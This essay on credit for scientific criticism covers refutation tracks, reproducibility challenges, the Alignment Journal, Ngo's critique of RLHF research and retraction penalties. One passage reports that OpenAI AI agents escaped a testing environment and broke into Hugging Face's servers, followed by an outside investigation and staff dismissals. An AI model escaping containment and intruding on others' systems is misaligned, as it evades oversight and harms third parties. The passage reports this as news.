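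Jordan was probably right about that. A paper would have taken him weeks, and its main result would have been that a familiar method works as well as people thought before 2024. Without that paper, a student who looks up the new optimizer in the research literature finds the claim but no reply. The case is better evidence about critics' incentives than about the optimizer, because no independent referee has examined Jordan's finding. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their anecdotes probably have two sides.

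In the dispute over "model collapse", by contrast, the original experiments were sound. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that generative models deteriorate quickly when each is trained on the previous one's output. Other teams found the same, and some drew alarming conclusions about an internet filling up with AI-written text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to the studies' assumption that each generation of models learns only from the latest model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on text from GPT-4.

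A simple case shows how much it matters to assume that new data replaces old data. Suppose each model fits a straight line to data, then generates a new batch of noisy data for its successor. If the new batch replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times what it was after the first. If developers instead keep all the old data and add each new batch to it, the newest batch at generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise shifts the fitted line by 1/*i* as much and adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total after *n* generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times the error after the first. This is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Experiments with real generative models trained on a mix of old and new data also found little or no deterioration.

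Repeating the original experiments would have produced the same results, but the critics showed that the conclusion depended on an assumption few developers would satisfy. Other researchers could check this as soon as the critics published it, without waiting to see whether models in 2030 collapse.

Gerstgrasser is also an author of the proposal, as are several others who worked on model collapse. Of the five contested papers the proposal describes at most length, three were criticized by one or more of its authors. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore know first-hand how hard it is to publish criticism, but they chose the examples, would benefit from the track, and do not estimate how often good criticism goes unpublished. The track might also reject one of the three criticisms, because it would exclude submissions that only dispute who deserves credit. In that case, Francesco Orabona argued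 that the main contribution of a prize-winning 2023 paper on optimization was already eight years old.

Publishing a correction may not be enough either. In 2020 OpenAI researchers studied improving a language model's answers by generating *n* of them and having a second model pick the best. They gave log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact distance between the resulting answers and the model's ordinary ones, and other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model optimises too hard for a flawed measure of human approval. The formula is only an upper limit on that distance. If a model gives the same answer every time, picking the best of four changes nothing and the distance is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Two teams have since published the correction. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew in 2025, nobody had checked whether it changes the earlier results.

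### Expected abuses and the role of the criticised authors

Schaeffer and colleagues expect some people to submit trivial complaints, disguise personal attacks as science or organise campaigns against researchers whose papers are highly cited. They also expect some refutations to be wrong. In one case, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. A team of critics announced that it did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

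The main protection would be involving the criticised authors. Referees would check that the authors knew of the objection and had a proper chance to answer it, possibly over several rounds. Reviewing could not always be anonymous, because the evidence might include public exchanges between the two sides. The proposal doesn't settle how much power the authors would have. They know the work best and have the most to lose, so it seems wise to print their reply beside the criticism but give them no vote on whether the criticism is accepted.

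A track that accepts only refutations would give critics a reason to find fault. Someone who spends three months checking a famous result and finds that it holds up has done useful work but would have nothing to submit. Over time, readers would see the results that failed a check but few of those that passed, and would come to think the field less reliable than it is. Conferences can avoid this by rewarding checks regardless of the outcome.

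### Reproduction studies at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has adopted something close to that. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018 as a small experiment in which researchers, many of them students, picked a published paper and tried to repeat its results. After eight editions, the challenge is an official track of the 2026 conference, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. The organisers had learned that researchers rarely put serious effort into reproduction without a reward, because it proposes nothing new and sets no records. To raise the reward, they moved the papers to TMLR, a more prestigious journal, in 2023, held their own conference at Princeton in 2025, and have now joined NeurIPS.

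Authors first submit to TMLR, which reviews papers year-round. If TMLR accepts a paper with at most minor revisions and certifies it as a reproducibility study, a committee lightly checks that it suits the track, and the authors present it at NeurIPS alongside the main papers. For 2026, they needed TMLR's decision by 30 September. The conference runs in Sydney from 6 to 13 December, so nobody can know yet whether employers will treat these papers like other NeurIPS papers. Employers have some reason not to, since NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* explains that the papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not the conference's.

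A reproduction study tests whether an experiment gives the same result when somebody else runs it, whereas a refutation argues that a claim is wrong or misleading. A result can be reproduced and still mislead, as with model collapse. A failed reproduction doesn't always refute a claim, since the second team may have made a mistake or left out a detail that the first team never wrote down. NeurIPS values careful failed reproductions as highly as successful ones, so authors gain nothing by exaggerating the faults they find. It also welcomes studies that test a claim in new settings, so some of the criticism of model collapse might qualify.

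The track mostly excludes objections to long-accepted ideas, because submissions must concern papers published since 2025. Jordan's complaint about a 2024 optimizer would not qualify. The certificate also does not always mark outside criticism. In May, TMLR (2026) gave it to a study of what makes a certain family of AI models good at planning physical actions, co-written by Yann LeCun, who proposed that family.

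### A journal for alignment research

Alignment researchers often publish on internet forums, where a popular post may get intense scrutiny and most others get very little. In 2026 the physicist Jess Riedel and the machine learning researcher Dan MacKinlay set up the Alignment Journal to provide more reliable criticism. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. Its website lists four papers under review. One of them, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, covers the limitations of more than twenty proposed ways of controlling a superintelligent AI, so at least one author already expects the journal to treat criticism as a contribution.

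The journal pays its reviewers. The founders initially planned to pay $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 a paper, which they compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce one. The pay does not depend on whether the reviewer recommends acceptance, so reviewers have no financial reason to invent or overlook faults.

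The journal publishes each accepted paper with a summary by one of the reviewers, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract and originally planned to pay $300 for. The summary tells readers about the paper's weaknesses and how it relates to earlier work. The founders had tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One paper there presented a mathematical model in which general abilities emerge abruptly once an AI system is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, warned readers that nothing in the model learns and that the paper doesn't explain why the abilities emerge so suddenly. Most journals would have sent those remarks only to the authors.

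ODYSSEY offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract, or about $850 a paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors after the conference. The organisers had feared quarrels over the abstracts and saw very few. This is weak evidence for paying reviewers, because ODYSSEY had no unpaid group for comparison and the conference deadline may have hurried reviewers anyway. The organisers also reported these results before they had paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought.

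The founders' plan gives reviewers less public credit when their criticism is serious enough to stop a paper from being published. If authors can't accept a summary, they may withdraw their paper, and the journal publishes neither. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw is still paid, but the journal rejects the paper and publishes no summary for the reviewer to sign. The founders tentatively proposed letting reviewers adapt their comments and post them elsewhere. An ordinary critic, who reads a paper years after it came out, has to write a new article.

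That critic may be welcome, since *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* invites refutations of published results, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and accounts of attempts that failed for a reason the author can explain. But the journal focuses on theory. A submission has to make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and the founders did not initially plan to publish replications of experiments. Someone who showed that a safety technique had beaten only a badly tuned alternative would probably have to publish elsewhere. The announcement also describes published articles as definitive and unchanging, and it includes no procedure for correcting errors found later.

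### Later judgement and payment for errors

The founders also planned a few awards. The editors would give some at acceptance and others later, such as one for the paper of the year. An editor who waits can see which papers other researchers relied on and which turned out to be wrong. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, has judged posts this way since 2019. Each winter its members nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous calendar year, so every post has had roughly one to two years to prove useful or mistaken. Authors often review their own posts and explain what they would now change. The delay helps correct for fashion, but members still vote mostly on posts, and a reviewer who explains why a popular post was wrong gets much less attention than the people who wrote the winning posts. LessWrong has sometimes paid prizes for good reviews to make up for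 this.

ERROR, a programme that psychologists at the University of Bern started in 2024, pays people to find errors in scientific papers, much as software companies pay people who report security flaws. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking an influential paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious any errors are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Reviewers therefore earn something even when they confirm a paper, which the proposed refutations track doesn't offer. However, the programme has to ask authors for permission, and those who suspect their work is wrong are the most likely to refuse. It is also small. The founders hoped to check 100 papers in four years with 250,000 francs.

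The Unjournal, a smaller organisation that works mostly on economics and policy, separates judging a paper from deciding whether to publish it. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* explains that the organisation commissions and publishes independent evaluations of research, including work on AI governance. Critical evaluations therefore remain available to readers, whereas critical reports to journals usually disappear.

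### What computers can check

In mathematics, computers can now do much of a critic's work. Mathematicians can rewrite a proof in a formal language so that a program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After years of work, the journal's referees were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but they could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales and a large team finished a formal version in 2014, and the checking software accepted it. A junior mathematician who suspects a gap in a famous proof no longer has to persuade its eminent author, because the program applies the same test to the step regardless of who questions it.

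Reproducing experiments is also becoming cheap. In July 2026, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, by ICML 2026 Agent Repro, invited people to run coding agents on that year's conference papers and publish the agents' findings on each claim. An automated judge checked the logs, and verified claims counted towards a public leaderboard. An agent that can rerun a comparison with better settings could have tested Jordan's complaint cheaply, and he might then have thought it worth writing up.

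AI systems are weaker at deciding whether a fault matters. The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 submissions for its 2026 meeting an AI review, for less than a dollar a paper. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine measures and were especially impressed by how well they caught technical errors. But the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and importance and tended to nitpick. Only 14 per cent of the reviewers in the survey said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

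Alignment researchers make many claims that no program can check. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a paper under review at the Alignment Journal, proves that in certain conditions an AI system could pass an idealised form of alignment training and still have catastrophic goals. A computer could verify the proof, but not that the idealised training resembles what developers really do, which a critic would probably challenge. Other claims concern systems much more capable than any that exist, so agents have no experiment to rerun.

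Some claims are too vague for anyone to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Carlini's criticism of InstaHide, a prize-winning scheme for hiding private training data. Its inventors called it private but never defined the word, and Carlini objected that "defining an attack necessarily requires a definition to break". A plan for keeping AI systems "aligned" or "under control" can have the same defect. A critic who shows that a plan makes no testable claim has found a serious fault in it without proving anything false, which is one reason Schaeffer and colleagues want their track to accept critiques as well as refutations.

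## The case for asking people to say when their approach failed

When a plan is too vague for critics to refute, the people who made it may be the only ones who know what they expected from it and whether it happened. Some alignment researchers conclude that early objectors will get credit only when the people who were wrong say so. Many decisions that shape a field also come without a published claim, since people rarely write down why they took a job at a company, funded a project or kept quiet about a colleague's bad argument.

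Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before he became a critic of the alignment field. In *What just happened?* (2026), he describes rereading a post by Adam Shimi that year and discovering that he had strongly downvoted it. Shimi was one of the few people to discuss criticism of AI companies before ChatGPT came out, and Ngo thinks he downvoted the post because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. LessWrong doesn't reveal who cast a vote, so Shimi could only have learned this from Ngo. Until then, Shimi might reasonably have assumed that readers found his argument weak.

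### Ngo's charge against alignment researchers

Many alignment researchers set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. Ngo argues that over the past decade they advanced capabilities a great deal and alignment rather little, and that almost none of the most influential ones have written an honest account of this. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano and several colleagues developed the method as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work humans can't easily check.

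RLHF also turned out to be a good way to make a product. OpenAI used it on its language models, and according to Ngo, ChatGPT combined those techniques with much of the code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Staff had justified WebGPT as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020, and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant, a forerunner of its Claude models, as a way to study alignment.

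The researchers often justified all this with the "overhang" argument. If careful people hold back, computing power and untried ideas pile up until someone uses them all at once, so faster progress now should mean slower and safer progress near the dangerous stage. Ngo complains that people applied this to whichever part of AI they happened to be speeding up, and assumed that some other part would hold progress back. He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want should not have much power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them accountable. He does not claim to know that faster progress has made the world worse.

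### Stating cruxes in advance

Ngo proposes that people state the cruxes of their important decisions, meaning the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. When a crux fails, they should either admit it or say publicly that they now rely on a different one. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had openly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders would have known how to respond when the company began to do so. Ngo also states a crux of his own, that research is reliably valuable if people of high integrity do it and aim at deep scientific understanding. Readers can hold him to that, though he could interpret "integrity" and "deep" in many ways.

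He wants individuals to do the judging because he thinks no institution in the field is reliable enough and statements by groups tend to leave nobody responsible. Each person would ask for an honest public discussion of what went wrong, watch who takes part sincerely, and use that in deciding whom to work for, fund or associate with. A central panel would also be hard to staff, since many of the people qualified to sit on it have worked at the companies. But individual judgements fall mostly on people who are already well known, and a person whom many readers have separately dismissed has nobody to appeal to.

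Some cruxes can fail much more visibly than others. Suppose a researcher joins an AI company because she believes it will let her publish her safety results and that somebody less careful would otherwise take the job. If the company blocks her papers for two years, everyone can see that she was wrong about publishing, but nothing she observes could show that she was wrong about the other candidate. People who want to avoid embarrassment will prefer to base their decisions on beliefs like the second, which can't be shown wrong, so Ngo's norm would work much better if it required at least one crux that could visibly fail by a stated date.

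Ngo soon had to withdraw a claim himself. He had praised researchers who kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI. In contrast, he described Amodei as unwilling to hold back even the 2020 "scaling laws" paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and size. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo knew otherwise. Ngo replied that he had only inferred his claim from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. He still suspected that the source was too charitable, but he retracted the sentence in a note beside it.

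A journal would probably have taken months to make this correction, and readers of the post now see the claim and its withdrawal together. But the correction was incomplete, because an earlier passage still cites the release of the same paper as evidence that Amodei was not following a sensible plan.

### Christiano's defence of his work

Christiano had already published a retrospective, a later account in which researchers say what they believed, what happened and what they got wrong. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, defended the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020.

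He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until someone has implemented the simple solutions. Few people would care how RLHF might fail on very capable systems if nobody had built it. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same machinery. He thought the downside was small, because other techniques worked nearly as well commercially and companies would have adopted RLHF soon anyway. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

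Christiano admitted that his schedule for applying the method to language models was about 2.5 times too optimistic, and that the more ambitious methods only started working with models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He also said that if training AI on human evaluations could never lead to a workable solution, most of the benefits he claimed would be imaginary. This is a crux in Ngo's sense, but it has no date or test attached, and alignment researchers still disagree about it.

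Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF was practically the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He compared ChatGPT's effect on the field to an extra $10 billion of investment. He wrote that he had argued in conversation for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled, though he said he might have the details wrong, that Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely because, if one were likely, researchers who cared only about capabilities would already have been working on the method. If both men had written down their forecasts, readers could now see how much credit Habryka's warning deserves.

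Christiano answered that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion came to between 2 and 5 per cent of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Their views had looked opposite at first, but their estimates ended up differing by a factor of about five.

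Some evidence came within weeks, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved very erratically and seemed to have had no RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that RLHF mattered commercially, but another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly. Ngo later cited Bing too, along with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. When a reader pressed him, he conceded that the real gap might be much smaller, because OpenAI had trained the small model to satisfy the kind of judges who then rated it.

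Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective but finds it very defensive, and points out that the first version didn't mention ChatGPT. In the Olympiad bet, Christiano had fixed the terms in advance and conceded when he lost. He had fixed no terms for judging RLHF, and without them a retrospective easily becomes a defence of the original work. But Ngo's complaint could also discourage retrospectives. Christiano still thinks he was right, and people in his position will learn not to write them if a community respects only admissions of failure.

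### Was a better course open?

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising capable AI systems, responded with the kind of crux that Ngo had asked for. Marks agreed that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and that, if it had made things worse, he should change it rather than plead that this time would be different. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that it had made things worse. He argued that nearly all progress on alignment makes AI more useful and therefore speeds up investment, and that Ngo had not weighed the faster investment against the benefits. Marks said current models could be much worse, for instance if they didn't write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo replied that weighing the two would require judgements about what would otherwise have happened, which he doesn't think anyone can make reliably.

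This is a serious problem for the proposal. Marks had named the belief that would change his career, and the proposal's author had no way to test it.

Other commenters doubted that holding back would have achieved much. One wrote that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly, and that alignment researchers would have gained extra years but had no influence at the leading companies and been afraid to do anything too useful. Another thought the whole community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own work, but the gap between the two estimates still suggests that the evidence does little to narrow people's guesses.

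It is also unclear how many people objected to RLHF at the time. One commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, had praised this line of OpenAI's research when it was new. Another clarified that Yudkowsky had mainly liked a follow-up paper, because it measured how far developers could push the method before it broke down. Ngo said this made him slightly more inclined to think that RLHF was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. If so, the field may owe early objectors less credit on this point than his history implies.

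Ngo wants a stricter norm, under which the community would presume that people are rationalising when they defend a decision by appealing to what would have happened without it. He would exempt people who have shown integrity by acting against their own interests, such as by publicly criticising an employer. The commenter he was arguing with preferred that people do their honest best with such questions, even if some of them fool themselves. The commenter has the stronger argument, because Ngo's charge that someone's work sped up AI also depends on a judgement that AI would have advanced more slowly without it, as much as Christiano's defence depends on such a judgement.

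### Credit for steps not taken

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, concluded that people get almost no credit for steps they chose not to take, which is a difficulty for any scheme that rewards foresight. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were weak at long tasks and how to improve them, for example by giving them space to write out intermediate thoughts. The members expected these ideas to speed up capabilities, so they published nothing about them and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks that if they had pursued the ideas, the group might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, the group struggled for several years to keep people and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026.

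Kulveit made a similar point about Kokotajlo, whom the field admires for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about AI. A Kokotajlo with even more foresight would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Public admissions of error may make this imbalance in credit worse, because people want to read about someone who made a mistake and then corrected it, while someone who avoided the mistake from the start has very little to tell.

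Ngo replied that communities that do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. Verifying restraint is the hard part. One commenter observed that anyone can claim not to have done something. Another pointed out that outsiders usually can't distinguish a researcher who turned down an AI company from one who would never have received an offer. (An offer letter would settle some of these cases.)

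For ideas that people keep to themselves, a commenter suggested publishing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. Kulveit's group could have posted a hash in 2023 and revealed the document once others had published the same ideas. Another commenter had considered this but gave up, because proving that he had a good version of an idea would take a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments. Someone could also cheat by posting fifty hashes and revealing only the two documents that turned out to be right, which would produce another list of vindicated outsiders. To prevent this, readers would have to insist that people reveal every document after a set period.

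### A journalist who changed his mind

Dylan Matthews made a simpler admission. In 2015, when he was a journalist at Vox, he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He found them preoccupied with AI, and worried in an article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract them from the world's poorest people. In 2026 he wrote that he had obviously been wrong. He named people from the conference who had gone on to devote their careers to AI, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.

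Matthews also said he had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks such institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had supposed. He had also been biased against anything that sounded like futurism. He is still very sceptical of forecasts of 30 per cent annual economic growth but no longer dismisses them, and he gives much more weight to predictions from the people who were early about AI. These details are more useful than an apology because readers can see which habits of thought misled him and check whether they share them.

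The admission was probably easy for him. Many of his colleagues would have been pleased to read it, because he had left journalism to work for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which had taken AI risk seriously for years. He also had only an opinion to give up, whereas to make a similar admission Christiano would have to disown several years of research and Marks would have to give up his job.

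henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, replied that being right can do more harm than being wrong. Effective altruists saw early that AI would matter, and some of them then helped to invent RLHF and to scale up language models. Matthews and Ngo looked back on much the same community in the same year. Matthews decided that he should have trusted it more, and Ngo that it shouldn't have much power. Both could be correct, since Matthews was judging its forecasts and Ngo its conduct. People can deserve credit for foreseeing powerful AI and still be a poor choice to build it.

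### What an admission costs

Many people expect to suffer for admitting an error, and researchers have tested this by studying retractions, in which authors or publishers formally withdraw published claims. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) used citation data from the Web of Science to compare authors' earlier papers with closely matched controls after a later paper was retracted. The earlier papers lost an average of 6.9 per cent of their citations a year relative to the controls, and the losses affected papers up to a decade old. When authors had reported the error themselves, their earlier papers showed no such loss.

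Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, followed 376 biomedical faculty members in the United States who had a retraction and 759 who did not. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier, sound papers fell by about 10 per cent relative to the comparison group. Eminent scientists lost more than less eminent ones when the cause was fraud or misconduct, but the study found no sign that eminence made a difference when the cause was an honest mistake. The three researchers attribute the fall to readers revising their opinion of all the scientist's other work.

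Smaller studies suggest that people overestimate the damage. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) gave 281 published scientists imaginary cases in which a finding failed to replicate. The scientists expected more harm to their reputations than their peers would have inflicted, and they thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. Mohammad Hosseini and colleagues (2018), in *Doing the Right Thing*, interviewed 14 researchers whose papers had been retracted for honest errors. All had worried about their careers, but all reported that their reputations had not suffered.

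None of this proves that reporting their own errors protects authors. Authors who do so probably made more innocent mistakes than others did, and may already have been more trusted, so their colleagues might have forgiven them anyway. Lu and colleagues also measured the effect on an author's other papers, but the author still loses the retracted one, which may be the paper that got them their job.

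Someone deciding whether to speak also faces a different comparison from the one in these studies, because the usual alternative to admitting an error is silence, and most errors probably never come out. Suppose an author would lose 7 per cent of the citations to earlier work if the error were exposed, but 1 per cent by admitting it. On those numbers alone, the author can expect to keep more citations by admitting the error only if the chance of exposure is above one in seven.

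Researchers who lose confidence in their own findings seem usually to keep quiet about it. Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2021) ran the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their findings. Contributors had to have lost confidence in the main result because of a flaw in the theory or methods, and to take responsibility for it. The open call produced 13 statements. In a separate survey of 316 researchers from several disciplines, 44 per cent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but they had rarely said so publicly. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be higher or lower. Still, the survey suggests that a field could learn a good deal by asking.

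These studies apply only loosely to alignment research, much of which appears on forums. An author there can quickly edit a post, as Ngo did, and no editor issues retraction notices for researchers to count. Citations also matter less in the field than votes, invitations, jobs and grants. A biologist who retracts a paper usually withdraws one result because of an identifiable fault, but Ngo is asking people to say that years of their work were misdirected, and they can nearly always find a reason to disagree.

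Forum readers may even reward admissions of failure. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian posts had won him more respect than he had while at OpenAI, and suggested that Ngo too might be following incentives. But a researcher who calls an employer's approach a failure may need a new job, and readers' approval won't replace a salary. Nobody appears to have measured what happens to alignment researchers who retract their claims. Someone could start by comparing LessWrong authors who corrected their own posts with those whom commenters had to correct, and tracking the votes and jobs each group received afterwards.

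The finding about misconduct is relevant to Ngo, who often describes his subjects as rationalising, insincere or lying. He may sometimes be right. But scientists seem to judge deception much more harshly than honest mistakes, so researchers who expect readers to treat an admission of error as an admission of dishonesty have a strong reason not to make one.

### Objecting inside a company

Employees also have to consider what their company will let them say. One commenter on Ngo's post had joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, when the company monitored all its researchers' public statements. If someone asked a researcher about the risk of human extinction from AI, the recommended answer was that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Researchers who caused controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting, and closer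 monitoring afterwards. Relaxing the policy took months of internal lobbying. DeepMind's public statements from those years are therefore a poor guide to which of its researchers objected early.

Three safety researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. News that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three published an open letter a week later, and OpenAI responded the next day.

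The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

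Outsiders can't choose between these accounts without seeing the messages, and the researchers might break further rules by publishing them. The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. This could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but don't know what it was, have good reason to tell outside evaluators less. OpenAI says its policies were clear. If it published the ones that cover evaluators such as METR, its researchers would know what they can safely disclose, and outsiders could check the next dismissal against them.

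## The case against special rewards for having been early

Opponents of special rewards can agree that companies and fields often treat early objectors badly, but they doubt that a bonus for being early would help. They think researchers who back a correct minority view already stand to gain a lot, and that the bonus would mostly reward luck and encourage bad objections.

### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

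Philosophers have used simple models to show how the desire for credit can keep an unpopular line of research going. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can work from X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays offer the better chance, so every chemist uses them, and the community fails because only model-building would have worked. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. Some of them may try model-building because they would have fewer rivals there, which gives their community a better chance.

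Kitcher assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win the prize, so a researcher's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Suppose ten researchers can choose between a main method with a 60 per cent chance of success and a minority method with a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one researcher is enough to give a method its full chance and that at most one of the methods can succeed. If all ten choose the main method, each has a 6 per cent chance of the prize. If one moves to the minority method, that researcher's chance rises to 10 per cent, and the field's chance of an answer rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The nine who stay have about 6.7 per cent each, and none of them would gain by following, because two researchers using the minority method would have only 5 per cent each.

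Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used a similar model to explain why the first discoverer gets nearly all the credit. Society usually gains little when somebody makes the same discovery again. Strevens compared this custom, the priority rule, with a scheme that rewards researchers for how much they improve the chance that their own line of research succeeds. Both spread researchers across several lines, but the priority rule sends more of them to the line with the best prospects, which he argued is better for society.

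If Strevens is right, a bonus for unpopular work could disrupt a good division of researchers between lines of research. Suppose a funder doubles the prize for success on the minority line. A second researcher would move to that line, because a 5 per cent chance of a double prize is worth more than a 6.7 per cent chance of an ordinary one. The field would gain nothing, since the line's chance of success would still be 10 per cent.

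Kitcher also considered scientists who must choose between two theories and want to be remembered as early champions of the one that wins. He found that they would tend to divide in proportion to the theories' chances, so 100 scientists facing odds of 55 to 45 would split 55 to 45. Being remembered this way is already a reward for being early, and no committee has to administer it. Alexander du Toit, for example, kept working on Wegener's continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the geophysical objections seemed insurmountable. Kitcher thought this was good for geology, even if the evidence made it an irrational choice for du Toit himself.

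### Where the models break down

It often takes more than one person to get a method working. Suppose each researcher on the main method has a 6 per cent chance of winning the prize. A researcher who switched to the minority method alone would have only a 2 per cent chance, but three who switched together would have a 24 per cent chance between them, or 8 per cent each. Nobody will switch alone, even though all three would do better by switching together. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group to a new method at once.

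The example also gives all the credit to one person, whereas real runners-up do fairly well. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's study of more than 1,600 races in structural biology. Papers that came second were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, and they received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years. Credit for runners-up weakens the incentive to leave a crowded line of research. In the original example, if each loser on the winning line received just 8 per cent of the winner's credit, the tenth researcher would do better to stay on the main line.

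In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested the assumption that researchers know what everyone else in their field is working on. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to reach its full chance of success. Researchers who could see all their colleagues' choices divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see only the colleagues near them, most chose the easier project. When they could see even fewer, nobody worked on the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg expected the priority rule to make the crowding worse. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examined ways the rule can fail.

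Hiring can also prevent credit from reaching the people who are right, because dissenters whom no department will hire can't stay in the field to receive it. In *Beetles*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) modelled tenured scientists who somewhat favour candidates who share their beliefs, and found that a field may then never settle on the true theory.

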